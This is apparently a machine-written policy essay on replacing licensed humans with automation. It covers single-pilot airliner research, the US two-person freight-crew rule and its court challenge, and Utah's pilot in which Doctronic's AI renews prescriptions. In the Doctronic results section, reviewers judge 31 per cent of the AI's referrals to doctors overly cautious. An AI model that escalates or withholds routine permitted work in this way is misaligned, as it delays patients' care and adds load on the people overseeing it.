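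Fatigue could affect the other pilot at the same time. One participant in the A320 experiment suggested that the pilot who had stayed awake alone for hours might be a bigger problem in an emergency than the one who had just woken. A pilot flying alone for two and a half hours also cannot leave the seat, though the average healthy pilot needs the toilet a little more than every two hours.

Finally, a pilot flying alone has no other pilot to cross-check with. Software can check predictable tasks, such as whether an entered altitude matches an instruction, but Rutten and colleagues found no substitute that covers every decision. Pilots can check their own work, but whatever caused a mistake may also cause them to miss it. In the Lisbon diversion, for example, the pilot had the information about the closure but overlooked it.

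If there is only one pilot for the whole flight, no second pilot is resting on board who could take over, so the aircraft must be able to fly and land itself, including just after take-off. Rutten and colleagues conclude that the pilot would mainly monitor the systems and make decisions when something unforeseen happened. This is a tacit-knowledge argument for keeping a person, but the pilot would have to make good decisions suddenly after hours with little to do.

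A pilot on the ground could take the place of the second pilot in the cockpit. The airline would still be paying for two pilots if each ground pilot assisted a single aircraft throughout its flight. It could save money by having each one watch several aircraft, but then one disruption might affect many aircraft at once, as with a fleet of remotely operated microreactors.

### What "cannot be demonstrated" means

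EASA concluded that, with current cockpits and within the limits of the research, equivalent safety for one pilot in cruise "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". This is a weaker claim than saying that flying with one pilot is less safe. Showing that would have required evidence that it causes more accidents, which the researchers did not have. They also lacked evidence that any increase is too small to matter, which they needed to show equivalence.

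Simulator experiments of this size could not have supplied it. Even if all nine A350 crews had handled the hydraulic failures perfectly, the true chance of a disaster in that situation could still have been as high as 28 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, by the same reasoning that applies to failure-free flights. The manufacturers had also given the consortium no details of their planned systems for detecting incapacitation or supporting the waking pilot, so the researchers could not judge whether those systems would work.

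Still, the study gives some reason to think that one pilot would be less safe in today's cockpits. The researchers expect that incapacitation would take longer to detect, and they found nothing that fully replaces cross-checking between pilots. The study leaves open whether a redesigned cockpit could make one pilot as safe as two.

EASA's standard puts the burden of proof on those who want to remove the second pilot. If the evidence is poor, the second pilot stays. That is reasonable when a mistake could kill hundreds of people, but it also means the rule could remain even if the second pilot is unnecessary.

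### The 1 per cent rule

Aviation doctors use a rough calculation called the 1 per cent rule to decide how much medical risk they can accept in a pilot. The rule shows how much an airliner's safety depends on having a second pilot.

Suppose a pilot has a 1 per cent chance of becoming incapacitated in a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so the chance in any one hour is about 0.01 / 8,760, or roughly one in a million. Now assume that incapacitation is dangerous only in the tenth of the flight nearest the ground, because at other times the second pilot has plenty of time to take over. Assume too that the second pilot fails to recover the aircraft in one critical case out of a hundred. The risk of a fatal accident per flight hour is then

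10^(−6) × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10^(−9)

or one in a billion. Regulators use about the same figure as the limit for catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems.

Removing the second pilot makes the risk a thousand times higher if the aircraft cannot land automatically. The factor of 0.01 disappears, which raises the risk a hundredfold. The factor of 0.1 disappears as well, since incapacitation in cruise was harmless only because somebody else could land. With nobody else on board, every incapacitation that lasts until the fuel runs out is fatal, and the risk is about one in a million per hour.

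An automatic system has to recover the aircraft in 999 cases out of 1,000 to bring the risk back to one in a billion. It also has to notice that the pilot needs help, and a very reliable landing system cannot make up for poor detection:

| Who or what takes over | Fatal accidents per flight hour |
|---|---|
| A second pilot | 1 in a billion |
| Nobody | 1 in a million |
| An automatic system that works 99% of the time | 10 in a billion |
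| An automatic system that works 99.9% of the time | 1 in a billion |
| The same 99.9% system, but it detects only 95% of incapacitations | About 51 in a billion |

False alarms add to the risk. If the system wrongly took control once in 100,000 hours, and one in 10,000 of those takeovers ended in a crash, false alarms alone would cause one fatal accident per billion hours.

The assumed rate of incapacitation is probably too high for most pilots. Roelen and colleagues give a range for sudden, complete incapacitation at each age. For pilots aged 55 to 64, the upper estimate is about one in a million per hour, and the lower is one-seventeenth of that. For those under 45, the range is from about one in a billion to 59 in a billion per hour. A young pilot flying alone with no backup would come close to the target on the lowest estimate, but the risk would be about 60 times the target on the highest.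 The lower estimates come from deaths from heart and circulatory disease and the upper ones from hospital admissions, so the true rate probably lies between them.

Accident records suggest that the second pilot makes a large difference. Rutten and colleagues cite US figures for 1980 to 1989. On scheduled airlines, the other pilot landed safely after all 51 recorded incapacitations. On charter and similar flights, there were 32 incapacitations and 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the figures come from accident data, which may omit lone pilots who fainted and recovered. The 51 safe landings also cannot confirm the assumed failure rate of 1 per cent, because they are compatible with a rate of up to about 6 per cent.

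The calculation also leaves out partial incapacitation, in which a pilot is impaired but has not collapsed. Pilots in the consortium's survey reported noticing it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. That figure includes severe tiredness, and pilots worried about the subject may have been more likely to answer. But even if the figure is ten times too high, partial incapacitation would still be much more common than sudden heart attacks, and current sensors detect it poorly.

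### Germanwings and the danger from a pilot

On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit while the Airbus A320 was cruising over France. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked the door and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The captain could not get back in, and the aircraft hit a mountain in the Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The automation had worked correctly and followed the co-pilot's instructions.

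Lubitz had a history of depression and had hidden his recent illness from his employer. Medical licensing is a weak defence against this kind of concealment. Roelen and colleagues estimate that aviation medicals miss at least half of pilots' mental health problems, because pilots hide them for fear of losing their licences.

The crash shows that a licensed human can add a risk that a machine would not. Removing one of two pilots would not necessarily reduce that risk. There would be fewer people who might deliberately crash the plane, but the remaining pilot would spend far longer alone. Lubitz acted when his colleague was out of the cockpit, as did the captain who crashed a Mozambican airliner in Namibia in 2013. Under the cruise concept, one pilot would be alone for two and a half hours on a schedule known in advance.

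Regulators first responded by recommending that two crew members be in the cockpit at all times, so a flight attendant would come in when a pilot left. EASA later let airlines decide whether to keep this practice based on their own risk assessments. A system that automatically prevented an aircraft from flying into a mountain would offer stronger protection, but it would have to override the pilot, who might need to take back control if the system's sensors or maps were wrong.

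### The best arguments on each side

The best safety argument of the pilots' unions is that a second pilot can share the work when no procedure fits the situation. In January 2009, birds disabled both engines of a US Airways jet shortly after takeoff from New York. In the under four minutes they had, Captain Chesley Sullenberger flew the aircraft and chose to land on the Hudson River while First Officer Jeffrey Skiles worked through the checklist for restarting the engines. All 155 people aboard survived. One pilot with better automation might have managed it too, but it is hardest to specify in advance what the automation should do in cases like this.

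The unions drew a second argument from the A350 trial, about commercial pressure. Pilots said they would hesitate to wake a colleague, particularly a captain, for something that might be trivial. If an airline had used the rest periods to plan a longer flight, waking the colleague might also leave the crew legally unable to reach the destination. A simulator cannot reproduce this pressure well, so pilots on real flights might call for help later than those in the experiment did.

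Pilots in the A320 experiment pointed out that first officers learn by flying with experienced captains, and would have fewer chances to do so if one of the two was usually asleep. An airline could save money on pilots for years before anyone noticed the loss of experience.

Manufacturers can reply that cockpits have changed. Several pilots in Rutten and colleagues' experiment said the double hydraulic failure was easy to handle in an A350 and would have been much harder in an older Airbus. Planned sleep might also be better than what happens now, since many surveyed pilots said they had fallen asleep in the cockpit or seen a colleague do so. In the A320 experiment, pilots who had the full rest period slept 99 minutes on average.

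Their strongest point is that one cause can disable both pilots. In 2005 the crew of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 lost consciousness because the cabin had not pressurised, and the aircraft flew on until it ran out of fuel and crashed near Athens, killing all 121 people on board. An automatic descent system might have saved them. This is a very good argument for adding such systems, but it supports removing a pilot only if they also do the rest of that pilot's job.

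The savings are uncertain. Rutten and colleagues found that most airline costs would stay the same under the cruise concept, while airlines would have to pay for new equipment and training. They thought airlines might benefit if regulators let crews work longer hours, but saw no sign that this was planned.

*EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (Gilbert, June 2025) describes the agency's decision as a pause. EASA itself says it has changed the order of the steps. Manufacturers should first develop the new technology, and airlines should use it with two pilots on board. The agency has in mind a "Smart Cockpit" that reduces workload, monitors the crew's alertness and protects against security threats. It would consider fewer pilots only after the equipment had proved its benefit in normal service.

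Evidence on flying with one pilot at the controls is hard to collect while the rules forbid it, but testing a pilot-monitoring system on ordinary two-pilot flights could provide some of it. These tests could measure how often the system raises false alarms and whether it notices a drowsy pilot before the other pilot does, but not how a pilot behaves after two hours alone or how long that pilot would wait before waking someone.

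## Freight train crews: a two-person rule made without accident statistics

American railroads ran a few freight trains with one person on board before any federal rule set a minimum crew size, so their regulator had a little of the direct evidence that aviation lacks. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA, 2022) found fourteen small freight railroads using one-person crews in 2016, and only seven of those still did in 2021. The largest railroads used two people on their main-line trains.

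In a normal crew, the locomotive engineer drives. The conductor is in charge of the train, keeps track of its cars, talks to dispatchers and gets off to deal with problems. Federal law requires a certificate for each job. Unlike the airline crew rule, it lets one person hold both certificates and do both jobs, so the certification rules allow a crew of one. Crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s.

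In April 2024 the FRA set the minimum crew size at two, with exceptions, in *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024). The agency had no statistics showing that one-person crews have more accidents. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule by two votes to one on 11 August 2026, in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026).

### From Lac-Mégantic to the 2024 rule

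In July 2013 an engineer working alone parked a crude-oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and went to a hotel for the night. He had set too few hand brakes and had tested them with the locomotives' air brakes still on. The lead locomotive later caught fire. Firefighters shut down its engine, and the air brakes slowly lost pressure. The train rolled into the town and derailed, and the explosions and fires killed 47 people.

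Nobody was on board when the train ran away, so a second crew member could only have helped beforehand, by setting more brakes or questioning the brake test. Canadian investigators could not conclude that the one-person crew had contributed to the accident. About 17 days after the accident, before the investigation finished, Canada's transport department ordered railways to put at least two people on trains hauling loaded tank cars of hazardous materials. It later made the requirement permanent.

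The FRA asked an advisory committee to study crew size. During that work, an oil train hit a derailed grain train near Casselton, North Dakota, and crew members helped keep the fire from spreading. One train had two crew members and the other had three. The committee's working group could not agree on a recommendation.

A 2015 FRA rule addresses the Lac-Mégantic mistake more directly by requiring a second qualified person to verify that certain hazardous trains are secure when a railroad leaves them unattended. A lone crew member can comply by calling the dispatcher, although the dispatcher cannot see how tightly the brakes are wound. This costs much less than putting a second person on every train.

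The FRA then proposed a general two-person minimum in *Train Crew Staffing* (2016), with exceptions for operations it believed posed no significant safety risk. It admitted having no "reliable or conclusive statistical data" on whether one-person crews were more or less safe. In 2019, under a new administration, it cited the same lack of data as a reason to withdraw the proposal, and now called the connection between crew size and the two accidents "tangential at best". The agency's head also relied on a consultants' study commissioned by the railroads' trade association, according to FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule*.

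In the withdrawal, the FRA also tried to override state laws that set minimum crew sizes. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit struck the withdrawal down in 2021, reasoning that the override in effect authorised one-person crews nationwide, which the FRA had not proposed, and that the agency had not addressed commenters' safety concerns. The court did not hold that the evidence supported a two-person rule.

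The agency restarted the rulemaking in 2022. It received about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5 per cent of them in favour. The final rule took effect on 10 June 2024.

### How a railroad can drop the second person

What a railroad must do to run a train with one person depends on its size and its cargo. There are separate provisions for tourist, passenger and some other operations, but the main freight routes are these:

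| Railroad and service | Requirement for a one-person crew |
|---|---|
| Small or regional railroad, service at least two years old when the rule took effect | Notify the FRA; may keep carrying hazardous materials if it already did |
| Small or regional railroad, new service without hazardous materials | Notify the FRA |
| Small or regional railroad, starting to carry hazardous materials with one person | Obtain special approval |
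| One of the largest railroads, any cargo | Obtain special approval |

A railroad that uses the notice route must also adopt rules on radio contact and accident response, and eventually fit an alerter in the locomotive. An alerter sounds an alarm if the engineer has not touched the controls for a while, and stops the train if the engineer still does not respond.

A railroad seeking special approval must do much more. It must describe the operation under 15 headings, including the route, maximum speed and number of cars. It must also list the hazards of one person working alone, calculate the risk from each, plan countermeasures and recalculate the risks. It must then show that the operation with those countermeasures is "as safe or safer" than one with a two-person crew. The FRA publishes the petition, takes comments for 60 days and normally decides within 120 days of receiving the petition.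 If approved, the railroad must report its safety data every year.

This is a full equivalence test. The 2022 proposal would have required only that the operation be "consistent with railroad safety", but the FRA wanted a clearer baseline. The final rule is looser in another respect, because it dropped the proposal's outright ban on one-person crews hauling certain hazardous materials.

The exception for established services is hard to reconcile with the rule's origins. The train at Lac-Mégantic belonged to a small railway, yet the American rule lets a small railroad that has already hauled oil with one person for two years continue after giving notice. The FRA argues that the two years provide a safety record it can judge, and that the alerter and the operating rules add protection. But two years of traffic on a small railroad provides almost no evidence about the risk of a rare disaster.

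The rule also sets fewer requirements for the second person than one might expect. In 2022 the FRA chose not to define the two crew members' duties, and noted that a railroad could pair someone certified as both engineer and conductor with a brakeman who had far less training. BLET, a union of engineers and trainmen, wants Congress to require one certified engineer and one certified conductor. Its president distinguishes "protecting a number" from protecting qualified professionals. The union has an interest in protecting its members' jobs, but the distinction matters if the second person is there to contribute knowledge, because requiring two people does not guarantee that the second has it.

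### The agency's four grounds

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit found four reasonable grounds for the rule in the FRA's explanation.

The regulator also cited two trends in support of the rule. Some freight trains are now nearly three miles long, which makes them harder to handle, and the rate of accidents caused by human factors rose by more than 40 per cent between 2013 and 2022. These are reasons to worry about railroads, but they are weak evidence about crew size. Almost every train in those years had at least two people on board, so the increase happened mostly with the crew size that the rule preserves. It might have been worse with smaller crews, but there is no way to tell from these figures.

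The research on crews' mental work is more relevant. The FRA relied on five reports that it had sponsored and one from a conference. *Cognitive and collaborative demands of freight conductor activities* (2012) is a cognitive task analysis, a method of finding out what skilled workers notice, know and decide as they do a job. The researchers watched crews at work, interviewed people by phone and held group discussions with experienced conductors, engineers and trainers. They identified five kinds of mental work that conductors do:

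- managing the make-up of the train
- coordinating with the engineer on the way
- communicating with dispatchers, customers and track workers
- diagnosing and handling unusual problems
- doing the paperwork

They concluded that the engineer and conductor work as one team, filling gaps in each other's knowledge and backing each other up. A 2009 companion study of engineers includes an example of tacit knowledge. Some engineers said they could tell where they were from the vibration of a stretch of track or the smell of a nearby farm.

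This research gives specific reasons why a lone engineer might miss something. But watching and interviewing crews cannot show how many more accidents one-person crews would have. The research also does not show whether an engineer who could call an expert by radio would do as well as one with a conductor in the cab.

Regulators also based the rule on the limits of Positive Train Control (PTC), which tracks a train and brakes it automatically if the engineer does not act in time. PTC must be designed to prevent four kinds of accident: collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, entry into zones where people are working, and movement through a switch left in the wrong position. Railroads did not finish installing it everywhere the law required until December 2020, and it still has outages and sometimes fails to start.

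The Federal Railroad Administration named eight conductor functions that PTC does not perform. The right-hand column below lists measures a railroad might offer in their place in a petition. The agency mentioned some of these measures but has not said that any of them would be enough.

| What PTC does not do | A possible substitute |
|---|---|
| Check that the engineer is awake, sober and off the phone | Alerter, cameras in the cab, meetings with a supervisor before and after each shift |
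| Fill gaps in the engineer's knowledge and help to diagnose problems | An expert on the radio |
| Help to secure the train with hand brakes | A worker who comes by road |
| Flag road crossings, or split a stopped train to unblock them | A worker who comes by road, after a delay |
| Update the list of cars after the crew adds or drops some | Electronic records |
| Watch the leading end when the engineer pushes cars from behind | A worker on the ground, or a camera |
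| Help the engineer to creep along slowly enough to stop for an obstacle | Lower speeds, or sensors that detect obstacles |
| Help if PTC fails or the train leaves the area it covers | Stopping until a second person arrives |

Setting hand brakes and splitting a train are physical jobs that do not fit any of the usual purposes of requiring a licensed human. They are a good reason to have a worker nearby, but they do not explain why that worker must hold a certificate or ride the whole way. The case for a second person in the cab depends more on keeping the engineer alert and handling unusual problems. On alertness, the FRA argued that cameras are less effective than a colleague, who can act as soon as something goes wrong.

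The last justification for the rule was public testimony. A former engineer described a small child on the track who did not react to the horn or bell. The conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive to warn the child, and the engineer credited him with saving the child's life. Another commenter said an ambulance would have waited much longer at a blocked crossing without a second crew member. A firefighters' union feared that a lone crew member might fail to tell rescuers what the train was carrying.

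Such accounts show that a second person sometimes prevents harm, but not how often, because people are unlikely to write in about journeys on which the conductor made no difference or distracted the engineer. The FRA thought such distraction was probably rare but had no data to estimate how often it happened. The 98.5 per cent figure adds little evidence, because commenters were self-selected and many had a direct interest in the outcome.

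### Judge Branch's dissent

Judge Elizabeth Branch would have struck down the rule for two reasons. One was that the FRA had reversed itself without an adequate explanation. In 2019 the agency found that six research reports did not show one-person crews to be less safe. In 2024 it said it had given those reports too little weight, but in her view it never explained why they now supported the opposite conclusion.

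She then checked the developments that the agency described as new. Its evidence for longer trains came from a study published in May 2019, the month of the withdrawal, which used data only through 2017. Its evidence for uncertainty about new technology came from a 2009 report that the FRA had already considered. Human-factor accidents had increased, but the agency had not connected them to crew size. She wrote that the rule did not identify any accident caused by running a train with one person instead of two.

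The majority answered that the Ninth Circuit had nullified the 2019 decision, so the FRA had no earlier policy to reverse. Branch replied that a court can cancel an order's legal effect without erasing its findings, and that the FRA had admitted changing its position. Her argument is stronger on the facts, because the reports had not changed, and an agency that draws opposite conclusions from the same reports should be able to say what it misread. The majority was more persuasive in arguing that the FRA could reasonably reconsider the research because the Ninth Circuit had faulted it for dismissing the concerns raised there.

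Branch's other reason was cost. The FRA estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years, mainly for alerters, paperwork and risk assessments. The estimate left out the wages of second crew members whom railroads would not otherwise employ. Assuming each conductor costs $100,000 a year, $6.6 million would pay for fewer than seven of them over the decade. The agency did not estimate the benefits in dollars because it lacked the data.

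The FRA left out second crew members' wages because, it said, a railroad can avoid them by obtaining special approval. The majority accepted this and added that these wages had made up only about $2 million of the $27.7 million in the agency's highest estimate for the 2016 proposal. But a railroad must still pay the second person while it waits for approval, and afterward if the FRA refuses. At the hearing, the FRA's lawyer said the agency expected two-person crews to remain the general rule.

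A better defence of the low figure is that labour agreements already prevented the largest railroads from using one-person crews, according to Vantuono in *FRA Crew Size Rule*. If those agreements would have lasted without the rule, it costs the big railroads almost nothing but also prevents no accidents on their trains. The rule might prevent accidents if the agreements would have lapsed, but then the railroads would certainly pay more in wages. The FRA claimed the safety benefit of stopping railroads from cutting crews but left out the savings they would have made.

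The omission also affected the agency's response to commenters who had warned that a costly rule would push freight onto trucks, which may be more dangerous. In *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements (New Technology and Automated Operations)*, part of the final rule, the FRA replied that the rule would cost less than the commenters projected. That reply relied on an estimate that left out the wages, the cost most likely to make a railroad raise its prices.

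### Does precaution justify the rule?

The majority argued mainly that agencies may act before a disaster. It quoted an earlier opinion by Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice: "An agency need not suffer the flood before building the levee." Branch accepted that agencies can make predictions, but argued that those predictions must rest on logic and evidence. The two sides disagree about whether plausible mechanisms and first-hand accounts are enough to justify a rule when nobody has measured its effect.

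Arithmetic supports the majority on one point. From 2016 to 2020 there were on average 1.05 human-factor accidents per million train miles. Suppose that one-person crews have *k* times as many. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a statistician needs enough traffic to produce roughly

[(1.96 + 0.84√*k*) / (*k* − 1)]²

accidents at the normal rate. If one person doubles the rate, that means about 10 accidents, or 9 million train miles. If one person raises it by a fifth, it means about 207 accidents, or nearly 200 million train miles. Say the seven small railroads together run a million miles a year with one person. They would need nine years to reveal a doubling and about two centuries to reveal a 20 per cent increase. The absence of any accident traced to a one-person crew is therefore weak evidence that such crews are safe. A moderate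 increase in risk would not have shown up.

A weakness of the precautionary argument is that it favours whatever crew size is already normal. A third person could also catch mistakes, set brakes and warn children, so the FRA's reasoning would have supported keeping three when railroads were cutting to two. American train accident rates fell steeply after 1980, while crews were still shrinking. Better track and equipment explain much of that improvement, so the lost crew members may still have been useful, but railroads were able to cut crews without becoming more dangerous overall.

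The rule's safety benefit also has to be large enough to justify the wages. Suppose that without the rule railroads would take 10,000 conductors off trains and save $100,000 a year on each, or $1 billion a year. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so preventing the 47 deaths at Lac-Mégantic would be worth about $600 million. Counting deaths alone, second crew members would have to prevent more than one such disaster every year to justify their wages. Including the damage to the town would lower that number, but disasters this large are far less frequent. Most of the benefit would therefore have to come from preventing ordinary accidents, which are common enough to count once large railroads run many trains with one person. The rarity of disasters justifies beginning cautiously, but not going without measurements for long.

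None of this makes the rule unlawful. The statute requires the FRA to treat safety as its highest priority but does not require it to weigh costs. The court considered only whether the agency had acted reasonably, and the railroads had not raised their general objection to the evidence in their opening brief. The ruling left the rule in force, and the two trade associations said afterward they were considering their options. The Trump administration had defended the rule in court, although the FRA had withdrawn the earlier proposal during Trump's first term.

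As policy, the rule is easier to defend if special approval is a real possibility. The railroads told the court that the test was "virtually impossible to satisfy in practice". The court called this speculation, which was fair, since they gave no evidence for it. But the FRA has already rejected most of the data that a large railroad might use. It said in 2022 that small railroads do not necessarily show what would happen on large ones, which run longer, heavier and faster trains. It also said that most foreign railways are too different to compare. That leaves one-person operation on large American railroads, which the rule forbids without approval. (Driverless ore trains and metros avoid some of these difficulties by running on closed or simpler systems.)

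The FRA could gather the missing evidence by approving one-person crews on a few quiet routes without hazardous cargo and publishing the annual reports. It could also test engineers in a simulator with and without a conductor, a comparison that the European pilot experiments lacked. A third option is to improve its accident records. In 2016 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, recommended that the FRA's accident form record how many crew members were in the controlling cab. The form recorded only how many were on the train, so it didn't show whether an engineer's colleague was in the next seat or several cars back.

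## Doctors: who may prescribe and diagnose when software can

To collect evidence, Utah suspended a licensing rule for one company, Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions. The railroad regulator could do roughly the same for one-person trains. Medicine suits this kind of experiment better than railways or airlines do, because a doctor can check each of the software's decisions before it takes effect, and the state can withdraw that check gradually.

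### Licensing a person and approving a product

A typical American state defines the practice of medicine as diagnosing, treating or prescribing for any human ailment, and forbids anyone without a licence from doing it. Under federal law, a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of "a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug".

States often move the lines between professions. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* that his department "draws and redraws those lines all the time". Utah has extended prescribing to nurse practitioners, physician assistants, psychologists and pharmacists, but each of those changes gave the power to people, not software.

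Medical software normally reaches patients through the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises a device for a stated use, based on evidence about that use. A medical licence is much broader, because a state that has examined a doctor lets them treat almost any condition. For situations the examination did not cover, the state relies on professional discipline, lawsuits and the doctor's own judgment.

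A doctor's involvement can also exempt software from FDA regulation as a medical device. Congress decided that some programs that advise health professionals are not devices, as long as the professional can independently review the basis for the advice. If a program acts without that professional, the FDA may treat it as a device and the state may treat it as an unlicensed practitioner.

Doctronic's executives consider their system part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). They would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The agency has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

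### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Utah's legislature created Boyd's office in 2024 and let it suspend state rules for one company at a time, with the consent of the agency that enforces them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) carries signatures from October 2025. The service went live in December 2025, according to Deseret News (2026), and Utah announced the Doctronic pilot on 6 January 2026.

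A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software checks the details against Surescripts, a national record of prescriptions. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and whether the drug is working. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose. The patient pays $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

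The software must pass a case to a doctor if the patient's answers conflict, the case is complicated, or the drug may be causing harm. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors. Every month, the company reports how many renewals the system accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed with it, and any complaints or injuries.

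At launch the system could renew 191 drugs, including statins, blood pressure tablets, antidepressants and contraceptives. The list excludes controlled substances such as narcotics and stimulants, injectable drugs, and antibiotics for short illnesses. It appears to include some drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, although the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says it excludes them. The same memorandum proposes requiring recent laboratory results before the system renews apixaban and rivaroxaban, two blood thinners on the list.

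### Whose name is on the prescription

Every renewal carries the name of a licensed physician whom Doctronic employs or contracts with. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that this puts "an accountable practitioner behind every order".

The agreement weakens that accountability. Utah's licensing division promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber, provided the doctor does not deal directly with the patient or another provider. This is fairer than the treatment of the captain of the *John McCain*, who was blamed for a system he had not designed. But once the doctor stops reviewing renewals, they will carry the name of someone who did not make the decision and does not risk a licence over it.

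An injured patient can still sue, because the agreement does not waive private remedies. No one knows how a court would divide the blame between doctor and company. Courts have not settled such questions, mostly because nobody has asked them to, according to the health law scholar Michelle Mello in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*.

The company is therefore best able to answer for a mistake. Utah requires it to insure itself or carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI, and Doctronic says it has such a policy. But Doctronic's terms of service said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, several months after launch, state officials proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The state now bars companies in its pilots from broadly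 disclaiming liability.

### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. They had learned of it only after it had started. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary, and look for side effects and new interactions. Without that review, they said, patients could stay on an outdated treatment for years.

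The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that doctors were still approving every renewal, so the pilot was already "operating safely at the standard of care". They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the board's role was advisory. They also complained that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

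The reply answers the objection only while a doctor checks everything, and the pilot is meant to end that stage. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warned in May that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, urged the board to press for safeguards that preserve physician oversight.

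The board's argument also has a weakness, because it described how doctors ought to renew prescriptions rather than how they often do. According to the state's May memorandum, a covering clinician often works through a queue of requests with little individual review. Utah also lets a pharmacist give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's permission. The memorandum has no national figures on how carefully doctors review renewals, so it doesn't show how often doctors do the reassessment the board described.

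The same memorandum addressed the criticism that the software cannot see a patient's full medical record. Surescripts records which drugs the patient has had, but a medical record might also reveal failing kidneys, a pregnancy, or a doctor's recent decision to stop the drug. State officials conceded that this information matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers. They considered requiring either access to the record or a free video appointment, but only recommended that Doctronic encourage one or the other and note why patients decline.

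They argued that a strict requirement would add only a little safety, because the drug list already left out the medicines for which a record matters most. They also thought that many ordinary renewals are based on about as little information as the software would have, and that the pilot would produce data on the safety of AI renewals that nobody has yet. A strict requirement could also shut out some of the people whom the pilot might help most, since about 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. This is a reasonable argument, because going without blood pressure tablets is also dangerous. But the state has little evidence so far that the pilot prevents such gaps in treatment. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it did not yet have robust evidence of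 benefits, because it planned to measure most of them in later phases.

Part of the dispute is about legitimacy. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the medical board, told the Associated Press that the state had in effect given board members no say. Officials have since set up a working group with the board and now bring new proposals to it. Doctors also have an occupational interest in prescription renewals, as pilots and conductors do in crew sizes, but the board's clinical concerns had some substance. The state removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from Doctronic's list because members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns.

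### The first results

Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the renewals in the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal 97 per cent of the time. The system sent the other 28 per cent of cases to a doctor, and reviewers thought 31 per cent of those referrals were overly cautious.

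Out of every 100 requests, the first doctor would have held back about six or seven renewals that the system would have issued, and the second doctor would also have held back about two of those. The system sent about nine other requests to a doctor unnecessarily. The 97 per cent figure is too favourable to the system, because a second doctor examined only the cases in which the first had disagreed with it. A second doctor would probably have disagreed with some of the approvals too.

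The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months, and Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at worst. The sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic, so the state has started an independent review. Outside testers who attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities.

The evidence from before launch was even weaker. Doctronic's application relied on a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its software and the clinicians chose the same leading diagnosis 81 per cent of the time and had matching treatment plans 99.2 per cent of the time. The company's founders helped run the study, which did not test renewals.

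The pilot was still in its first phase in July 2026, when the company told reporters it expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The pilot's initial term ended in October, and it could continue only if the state granted an extension. It is unclear whether the state did.

### Taking the reviewer away in stages

Utah has approved other pilots that remove the doctor in similar steps. Legion Health's system renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. Nolla Health's system goes further by issuing first prescriptions. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), adults with non-severe acne can get creams and other topical treatments from it without an appointment. The system can choose only from treatment pathways its makers approved in advance.

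| | Doctor approves each prescription first | Doctor checks each one afterwards | Later checks | Agreement needed to advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients, since changed to 250 prescriptions in each drug group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month | Agreement names the measures but no pass mark |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random monthly sample | Over 98%, then over 99% |
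| Nolla | First 100 patients | Next 500 patients | Weekly sample | At least 95%, and no failure to stop when required |

Doctronic's original threshold of 250 patients was very low for a list of 191 drugs, because doctors would have reviewed an average of only 1.3 cases per drug. The state's change to 250 prescriptions per group is a large improvement. If the groups follow the list's drug classes, of which there are at least nine, doctors will review at least 2,250 renewals before the whole list is automated. Some drugs would still get only a few reviews, because the cardiovascular class alone contains dozens of drugs.

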